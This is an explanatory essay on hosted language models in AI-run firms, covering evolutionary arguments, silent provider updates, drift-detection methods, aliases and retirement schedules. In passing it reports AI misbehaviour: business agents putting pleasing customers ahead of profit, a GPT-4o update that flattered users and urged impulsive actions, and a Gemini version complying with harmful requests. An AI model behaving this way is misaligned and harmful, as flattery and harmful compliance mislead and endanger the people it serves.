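# Provider-pushed model updates and retirements across AI-run firms

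## Hosted models, AI-run firms and the conditions for natural selection

A hosted model is an AI model that one company, the provider, runs on its own servers and other companies pay to use over the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models this way. Many businesses now give part of their work to AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a hosted model, let it choose the next step, and carry out that step with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. An AI-run firm is a business in which agents make most of the operating decisions, regardless of who legally owns it.

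A provider can alter, replace or withdraw a model for all its customers at once. When such a change reaches a thousand AI-run firms on the same day, none of them has inherited it from a parent firm. This fits poorly with the view of some writers, who expect these firms to evolve by natural selection, roughly as organisms do, because software, unlike people, is easy to copy.

### What a firm rents and what it keeps

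A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's machines. The customer sends a request containing text, a model name and an account key, and the provider's servers run the text through the weights and return an answer. The provider decides which weights the name refers to, what software serves them, what filters surround them and how long the service lasts. A customer can complain or leave, but cannot inspect the weights, keep a copy of them or repair the model. A firm has more control if it downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) and runs it on its own hardware, because nobody else can change the file.

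A firm's own layer is everything it keeps apart from the hosted model: prompts (the standing instructions sent with each request), memory files, tools, data, contracts and money. The firm's history is stored in this layer because ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an example. Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the attendance policy, which Luna had written and then lost track of. Such a policy is part of the shop's records and was never trained into the model.

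The line between the two parts can move. In its announcement of the Agents API, a service for building agents, OpenAI offers to run the harness as well. The harness is the program that passes a model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model. One customer quoted in the announcement says that "the environment, context, and UX stay ours", but in the sample code on the same page, the working environment also runs on OpenAI's machines. A workable test is who can change a component without asking the other party. By that test, a harness that OpenAI runs is part of the provider's side, as the model is, and the firm controls less of the system than its owner may think.

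An imaginary online shop that sells posters printed to order illustrates the division. One agent answers customers, another sets prices and buys advertisements, and a third deals with the printer. All three call the same hosted model. The shop's own layer contains a page of instructions, a memory file with notes on past complaints, a customer list, a web address, a contract with the printer and $1,000 in the bank. The instructions allow refunds for damaged prints within thirty days. If a customer asks for a refund on day 35 with a sad story, the outcome depends on both the written limit and how readily the model gives in to pleas. The model's tendency to give in can matter a good deal. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that the company's business agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

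The owner, or an agent with the authority, opens a daughter shop by copying the instructions and the memory file into a new account, which takes minutes. The two shops have to split the bank balance, which can't be copied, and the printer has to sign a second contract.

### AI-run firms in late 2026

Most reports of companies without staff describe businesses that people supervise closely. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), an article from the Financial Times, collects several examples. One entrepreneur has a drug in animal testing and no employees; according to an investor who met him, agents drove the choice of disease, the research and the trial design. Two founders from Helsinki let an agent co-ordinate roughly $500,000 of spending on a new laboratory, from buying instruments to instructing contractors. A London start-up consists of two men with five screens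 each, but its founder complains that it is exhausting to keep checking the agents' work and handing out new tasks, so people still supervise that business closely. The article also reports 28,100 British incorporations in application software in half a year, up 40 per cent, which shows that founding a firm has become cheap but not how many of those firms agents run.

Software for going further is available, either paid or free. For *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend with an open-source program that arranges agents as a company, with an organisation chart, goals, budgets and points at which a person must approve. Ganglani concluded that a "zero-human" company still needs a human. The vendor of *NanoCorp* claims more autonomy for its own product. According to its Y Combinator listing, one prompt creates a company whose agent maximises revenue and tries to avoid bankruptcy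 "with no human intervention".

The best-documented cases are demonstrations, most of them staged by Andon Labs of San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card to open a shop, Andon Market. They said they wanted to learn what such a system can handle and had no plan for a chain. Luna runs on Anthropic's model, Claude. It accepted the title of "de facto CEO" in conversation with Sherwood News, but the title overstates its role. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) notes that the founders helped with the lease and permits, and that Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff and steps in when needed. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays reporting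 by SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, and the shop's human clerk felt almost as though he ran the place himself, next to "an AI that has a checklist".

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson is more positive about the company's older project, a vending machine in Anthropic's office, and told Fortune (2026) that he doubts humans could do much better. He has a stake in the matter, since in September his company opened Pion, its platform for autonomous businesses, to outside users as a research preview.

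Andon Labs' latest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, comes closest to the imaginary poster shop. Models think up their own online businesses and compete for real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which three hosted models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each started five businesses on 30 November. Every business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser, email and the power to create further agents, and no human could help. The rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. After 77 hours all fifteen businesses had lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89. It spent little on advertising and made no sales. Among the other models' businesses, a shop called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral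 Programs made two and lost $503.

Three days is too short to conclude that a business has failed, since many sound shops lose money in their first week. The test does show that agents can now set up and operate a shop without help. In August 2025, Andon Labs had judged its agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. AI-run firms therefore exist, but people supply their capital and are usually on hand to step in. A firm that covers its own expenses without human backing has so far only been promised in advertisements. The evolutionary argument depends on successful firms copying themselves, but the shops in the test were created separately, and none of the cases above involves a successful AI-run firm that made a copy of itself.

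### Lewontin's three conditions

What would it take for such firms to evolve? The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. In slightly simpler words they are:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
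2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (fitness is heritable).

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin pointed out that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission will do as well as genes. Nor do they require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. In his view, any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he applied the argument to molecules, cells, populations and whole communities. He also remarked that for units other than the individual organism there was much theory but almost no direct verification, and the same caution applies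 to firms.

The poster shop and its competitors easily meet the condition of variation, since they differ in their prices, instructions, suppliers and notes, and in which hosted model they rent. Differential fitness means that some shops fail and others last long enough to found daughter shops. Growth counts only indirectly, because a shop that triples its sales is still one shop, though it can pay for more copies and survive a bad month. Inheritance means that daughter shops tend to repeat whatever made the parent shop do well or badly.

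A calculation with invented numbers shows why the last condition matters. Suppose there are 100 poster shops, half of them strict about refunds and half generous. Strict shops leave an average of 1.2 daughters each before they close, and generous shops leave 0.8. If daughters keep their mother's refund policy, the next generation has 60 strict shops and 40 generous ones, and the one after that has 72 and 32. The strict share rises from 50 per cent to 60 and then to 69. If each daughter is equally likely to be strict or generous, whatever her mother's policy, the strict share stays at 50 per cent, even though generous shops still leave fewer daughters.

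Lewontin later restated the third condition in terms of traits. In his 1985 version, given in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, offspring resemble their parents, and individuals resemble their relatives more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The comparison with unrelated individuals matters for AI-run firms because two poster shops that rent the same model may handle a late refund identically although neither descends from the other.

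### Why some expect AI-run firms to evolve

Ordinary companies already vary, compete and go bankrupt, but they do not evolve in any impressive way. Gwern Branwen attributes this to poor copying in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on how markets and evolution discipline faster methods of planning. When a bacterium divides, the result is hard to tell from the original, but a division spun off from a corporation may be quite unlike its parent and lack whatever made the parent good. Large differences in efficiency between companies persist for years, yet the best companies do not clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Corporations, in Gwern's phrase, are "made of people", and they have no DNA to copy. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, an older essay from the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly argues that a company owes much of its character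 to its key officers, who cannot split in two.

Franchises are the obvious exception. A hamburger chain uses manuals to reproduce its outlets fairly faithfully. But franchising tends to work well for simple businesses, where a manual captures most of the know-how that matters, so franchises support Gwern's diagnosis more than they weaken it.

In an AI-run firm, nearly all the know-how is in writing or in software. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, builds on Gwern's argument here. If the workers and managers are AIs, a firm can copy its best engineer, its chief executive or a whole team that works well together. Copies can specialise and then pool what they have learned. A successful firm could serve as the template for a descendant organisation, culture included, and markets would continue to select among the results. Human firms cannot do this, and Patel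 regards it as the most profound difference between them and AI-run firms.

He writes in the essay's opening note that he is "25% sure" it roughly describes how such firms will work. His subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able to do basically anything that a human can, and he warns that he is not predicting what GPT-5 would do. A shop that loses $89 in three days is therefore not evidence against his view, but he offers no data to support it either.

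Patel's essay also assumes that the firm fully controls its models, which is less obvious but matters more here. The firm distils smaller copies from a large model and may even edit the weights to store a new insight. A firm that rents a hosted model can do these things only if the provider sells them as a service. It can start as many agents as it can pay for, but its rivals can do the same with the same model at the same prices. It can pass its own layer to a daughter firm, which then rents the rest from the provider, as the parent firm did.

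Suppose the provider behind the poster shops releases an update, and agents that used to make exceptions for a sad story now enforce the thirty-day limit. Every generous shop on that model becomes strict overnight. This happens without any shop failing or founding a daughter, and it affects related and unrelated shops alike. Shops that rent from another provider carry on as before. In Andon Labs' test, such an update to one model would have reached five of the fifteen businesses. If firms can inherit only part of what makes them succeed or fail, and an outside company can rewrite the rest for all of them at once, how much of the case that they will evolve by natural selection still holds?

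## Silent changes behind an unchanged model name

The update that made every generous poster shop strict overnight was a made-up example, but providers do sometimes change their models without telling anyone. A silent change is an update in which the provider alters a model's behaviour without changing its name or giving notice. The shop's agents keep sending requests to the same model name, and if the owner notices the change at all, it is through the refunds.

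Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a survey of what providers disclose, use a slightly wider definition. They call an update silent unless the provider publicly ties it to a named version and a date, so a vague release note doesn't count as notice. On either definition the weights may stay exactly as they were. A request passes through several components on the provider's side, and a change to any of them can alter the answer:

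- Weights. The provider trains the model further, or puts a smaller imitation of it behind the same name.
- Numerical precision. Storing the weights with fewer digits, known as quantization, saves memory and money and slightly alters the answers. Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves each model.
- Serving software and hardware. Different chips, or different programs for running the model on them, produce slightly different numbers.
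- Hidden instructions. Many providers place a system prompt of their own before the user's text. The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a tampered or faulty system prompt three times in 2025, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once.
- Safety filters. Separate programs screen requests and answers. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests) lacks that filter.
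- Routing. The provider's servers pass some requests to another model, or to a machine with different settings.

An owner can't conclude from one odd answer that any of this has happened. A model normally picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one, but answers can vary even at temperature zero. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests in each batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average.

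A real change moves the average. Suppose the poster shop's owner sends the agent the same day-35 plea 100 times on Monday, and the agent grants 30 refunds. The owner repeats the test on Tuesday, and it grants 36. Chance alone will often produce a gap of that size. If Tuesday's count were 60 instead, chance would not be a plausible explanation, but the owner still wouldn't know which of the six components had changed.

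### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence of drift dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, code, sensitive questions and several other tasks. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. Without checking any numbers, a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime". The apparent loss of skill may have been only a change in which answer the model tended to guess.

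With composite numbers added to the test, the revised paper reports a fall in accuracy from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on an even mixture of primes and composites, so the June figure is about what blind guessing would produce, while the March figure is well above it. The objection therefore rules out a near-total collapse, but there is still a real difference between the versions. The three researchers attribute part of it to the June version being less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. However, GPT-3.5 did much better on the primes in June than in March, and GPT-4 improved at questions that require combining several facts.

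For a firm that rents a model, the versions the study compared matter more than its prime-number results. OpenAI had given the March and June models separate dated names, and Chauvin and colleagues note that they were "explicitly not the same version". The study therefore shows what can happen when a firm uses an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. It is not evidence that a pinned version, a dated one that a customer chooses so that the model stays the same, changed after its release.

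### What OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted

Only the provider can see exactly what it changed, so its own accounts are the most direct evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had been given the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

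OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both went well. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update based on the test and trial results.

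OpenAI also admits that it did not announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. By Abraham and Bucknall's definition, that is a silent update. But it happened in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence of changes to pinned API versions, which a firm's agents would normally use.

Anthropic's problems in the summer of 2025 affected its API and were accidental. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces weeks of complaints about Claude models to three overlapping faults in how the company served them.

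On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first the error affected 0.8 per cent of requests to that model. On 29 August a routine change in how the servers shared their load made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were misrouted. Some customers were affected more than others because routing was "sticky", so a customer whose request reached a wrong server was likely to reach the same server with the next one. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud, which also sells access to Claude, the share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18 per cent.

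On 25 August a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question could include Thai characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The remaining fault was in the software that selects tokens. Some of the arithmetic ran at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit, so different parts of the system could calculate different likeliest tokens, and the right one could be dropped altogether. Anthropic had used a workaround for this since December 2024 and removed it after making what it believed was a proper repair. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, in which a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

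Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, thirty days after the error first appeared. Users had begun complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual scattered complaints, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this. If a provider with full access to its own machines needs a month to notice that its product has changed, a customer with twenty conversations a day has little chance of noticing.

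In April 2026 Anthropic published a comparable post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about the harness around the model. On 4 March the company had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. A notice in the product explained this, so the change wasn't silent. On 26 March the company released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared again at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. In one later evaluation, this instruction lowered performance by 3 per cent. The company had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Fortune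 reported that month that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected, so a poster shop that called Claude through the API from its own harness would have noticed nothing. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and a shop built with that kit could have had an agent lose track of its task halfway through a long job.

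All these accounts followed public complaints. A change that drew no complaints would leave no post-mortem, so these accounts can't show how common silent changes are.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Measuring how often models change requires constant monitoring, which tends to be expensive. One volunteer project ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost of hourly checks to about 14 cents a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1 by requesting only one token.

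Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest few, called log probabilities, along with the answer. These are far more informative than the token alone, because they shift when the calculation changes even if the same token still wins. The monitoring works as follows:

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
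2. Repeat this every hour.
3. For each token, average its log probability over the latest 24 samples, and separately over the 24 before those. If a token is missing from one sample's list, fill in the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
5. Report a suspected change if S exceeds 1.0 and also lies at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent mean.

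With n tokens, earlier averages a₁ to aₙ and later averages b₁ to bₙ, the formula is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

Suppose only three tokens appear. Their averages are −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on Monday and −1.7, −0.4 and −4.0 on Tuesday. The differences are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so S is 1.1 and passes the first threshold. A difference of 1 on this scale is large because it means a token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The second threshold prevents false alarms from models whose probabilities always fluctuate widely.

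The researchers could be stricter in the field because the underlying signal is so sensitive. In the laboratory, they made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, each with a little extra training, added noise or some of the weights removed. The statistical test they used on these copies did not have the two thresholds. It pooled the samples from the original and the altered copy, reshuffled them many times, and counted how often chance alone gave an S at least as large as the real one. The test detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary extra training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of altered models from originals, it scored 0.915. A set of algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year to run hourly.

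Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
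| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done and the method can't distinguish new weights from a new graphics card. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

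Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A customer who rents such a model from a hosting company doesn't control how the company runs it. The company may quantize the weights or replace the software and chips, whereas nobody else can alter a copy the customer has downloaded. The sample also accounts for part of the imbalance, because around four in five endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve open-weight models.

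OpenAI's row is the most interesting one for a firm that relies on pinned versions. Its 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, although the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year would predict about six. One of them was a dated version of GPT-4o, which looked steady from June to December, while Azure's GPT-4o showed a suspected change over the same months. If changes occur independently across endpoints, OpenAI's result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The list of providers includes neither Anthropic nor Google. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities.

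The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. A provider can also cut off access later. One afternoon in September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted them. The test is also narrow because it uses a single letter, which won't set off a safety filter. A stricter filter would therefore go unnoticed, as would a change that only makes long answers shorter.

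### Border inputs and behavioural fingerprints

Two newer methods work without log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a tiny change in the weights won't alter it. If two tokens are tied, the answers split between them, and a tiny change is enough to break the tie. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for an ordinary prompt but, for almost any small change in the weights, grows without limit for a tied one.

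Their method, B3IT, first sends many random inputs, each three times, at the lowest temperature the provider allows. It keeps the inputs that produce more than one answer and samples them further to measure how often each answer appears. Later it sends them again and compares the results. If one of these inputs now produces only one answer, that is a sign that something has changed. Finding suitable inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested, and the team demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints at 34 providers. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

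Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), sends every model the same questions. Every few hours, it collects a "fingerprint" of an endpoint from 800 requests, each answered in a few tokens. It converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together, and measures the distance between the new set and a baseline set. It then reshuffles the answers repeatedly to estimate how often chance would produce such a distance. Evidence accumulates across fingerprints, and when it crosses a threshold, the system declares a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

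In controlled trials, the monitor detected a change of model, version, serving software or precision at the next fingerprint. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The monitor has one confirmed success in the field. In December 2025 it flagged a change in the model Kimi K2 at a host called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The month before, the same model at another host, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm with nearly every fingerprint, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed perfectly stable. When alarms occur every few hours, they can't be used to tell when an important change happened. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that mixed hardware can make it hard to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that constantly varies.

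B3IT has different limitations. It checks only the first token, using inputs chosen for one endpoint, and it may need to find new inputs after a change. Border inputs are hard to find on a minority of endpoints. Short random inputs are also unlikely to show that a model has become stricter about refunds, unless the same update also disturbs the tied tokens. Stability Monitor's natural-language prompts are closer to ordinary use, but the set is fixed, so it could miss a change confined to other topics.

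Faults that affect only a share of requests are hard to detect with any of these methods. When Anthropic's routing error began, it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model. At that rate, an hourly probe would be misrouted about once in five days, as would six or so of the 800 requests in a fingerprint. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized copy of a large Llama model with answers from the original, and found that a statistical comparison of the texts did no better than chance when the copy supplied only 20 per cent of them. Anthropic's error peaked at 16 per cent, though the comparison isn't exact, since a badly configured server may do more damage than mild quantization. Sticky routing, which keeps sending an account's requests to the same server, could also leave a monitor with its own account on a healthy server while agents on other accounts were sent to a faulty one.

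### Claims that pinned versions drift

Software vendors and bloggers often claim more than these measurements show. tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade Trap* (2026) warns that providers may update the weights behind a dated name such as gpt-4-0613, and that 91 per cent of language models in commercial use drift measurably within 90 days. It also says a study of ChatGPT found differences "across the same version identifier measured months apart". If that is the 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the description is wrong, because they compared two versions with different dates.

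The 91 per cent figure is much higher than the best available data show. Chauvin and colleagues tracked each endpoint for 83 days on average, close to the same 90 days, and saw suspected changes in 29 of 189, or 15 per cent. Their field thresholds were high and must have missed small shifts, so the true share may well be larger. But it would have to be six times the observed share to reach 91 per cent, and among OpenAI's endpoints the observed share was zero.

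There is some evidence, however, that a pinned model's behaviour can change. *The name is not the model*, a single author's test on the forum LessWrong, records a dated version of Google's Gemini complying with 57 per cent of harmful requests at first and 19 per cent twelve days later, but it used one model through one gateway, with a single answer per request. A provider may have retrained a pinned model in secret, but none has admitted it in the accounts above, and no outside test described here can tell retrained weights from a change in the software around them. Without a primary source, the claim is unproven. Anthropic's faults of 2025, which did not come from the weights, show that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed.

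### Safety evaluations and the model served

Documentation could settle some of this if it let customers check which model had answered. Providers test their models before release and publish the results. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, examined whether the public documents of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosting companies) connect those results to the model that answers requests today. A complete link requires a named version that the provider evaluated, a version label that customers can see in the API, and a clear rule on which later changes call for a new evaluation. None of the 13 met all three requirements. The audit also ran repeated probes over 30 days and found that behaviour varied, but without a complete link nobody could attribute the variation to a cause.

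Abraham and Bucknall's survey of nine developers and seven hosts also found that, although all nine developers offer versioned names and seven publish numerical safety results, none gives outsiders a way to match an answer from the API to the evaluation of the model that produced it. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers a version dated 7 August 2025, and the document doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closest because it names the version it evaluated, but customers still have to trust that the same version is answering them. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so the totals for individual companies may be slightly off. The finding that none of the nine offers a way to match answers to evaluations is less sensitive to such errors, and the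 two researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

Customers can be given ways to detect silent changes. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels every deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer who has recorded the code can later check that nothing in the package has changed. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that could certify which model is running, though providers would have to adopt it. Customers who monitor a model closely could also breach their contracts, because six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either outright or through clauses against competing products that might cover it.

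*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper addressed to a machine-learning conference, proposes that researchers who rely on a hosted model publish a small set of test requests and a script to rerun them. A firm could do much the same. The poster shop, for example, might keep fifty old refund requests, including a few sad stories from day 35, and send them to its agent every night. The owner would then find out that the agent had become stricter about refunds before customers did, though the answers wouldn't show what the provider had changed or whether it had changed anything on purpose.

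## Aliases, pinned versions and retirement dates

The poster shop's owner can use a nightly test to detect that an agent has changed. To prevent such changes, the owner can try naming an exact model version in every request. How well this works depends on what the name refers to and how long the provider keeps that version in service.

### What a model name refers to

The provider's servers look up the model name in each request to determine which model to run. The provider can point an alias to a new model at any time, and requests from every customer who uses the alias then go to that model. For a pinned version, the provider promises to keep the name pointing to the same model until it retires that version.

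OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of the alias chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and updates to it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. A shop that used it may therefore have had six different models in under seven months. Until June the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and since August it has pointed to the latest model for paying subscribers. The entries don't name the version behind the alias or describe how its answers differ, so these are silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, even though OpenAI announced them.

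In July 2026 *Chat Latest*, OpenAI's reference page for the alias, offered no dated version to pin, so customers who liked one month's model couldn't keep it. OpenAI recommends models other than this alias for commercial use. Customers had already complained about the lack of a pinned version with an earlier alias, gpt-5-chat-latest. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer had found after much trial and error that gpt-5-chat-latest suited a task better than GPT-5, but couldn't pin it. OpenAI shut down gpt-5-chat-latest on 23 July 2026.

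With other aliases, customers can stay on the older version after an update. On 13 January 2026 OpenAI moved several audio and video aliases to versions from December 2025 and listed the dated names of the older versions for customers who preferred them. Users of gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model, could keep the older version for about six months, until OpenAI shut it down in July.

The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a pinned version. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and now gives any updated model a new name. A name can also become an alias later. When Google shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March 2026, it pointed the old name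 to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, so customers who thought they had chosen a particular version were now using an alias.

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a pinned name, but the promise does not cover the surrounding servers and filters. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to these components the most likely cause, which is consistent with its account of the 2025 faults.

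### Notice periods and the day of retirement

Providers usually announce a retirement in advance and call the announcement a deprecation. A deprecated model normally keeps working until its retirement date. The notice period varies widely, and so does what happens to requests sent after the retirement date.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three for image generators and specialised variants such as coding models. Preview models, which it releases for early testing, may get as little as two weeks. All these periods have an exception for safety or compliance concerns. After the shutdown date, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI can also change these terms. In August 2026, its *Deprecations* did not include image generators in the three-month category. By November it did, and OpenAI had given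 three months' notice for gpt-image-2, a model from April.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after that. The company has sometimes given much more notice, including more than six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. But all five notices from December 2025 to September 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, so a firm should plan for the minimum. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only where it operates the service. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud follow their own schedules.

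Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as the point at which a model is completely turned off. Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026, as it had announced in February. For several later models, it has instead kept the old name working and sent requests to a newer model. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash had replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash and that it was already rerouting requests from the old model to the new one. It had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, and Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of the replacement.

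According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated the older gemini-2.5-pro on 2 November. Customers had 29 days before Google began routing their requests to gemini-3.8-flash on 1 December and charging that model's rates. Google also warns of breaking changes, including new checks on tool calls, a different control for how long the model thinks and the removal of the temperature setting. A rerouted request may therefore fail because its format is out of date.

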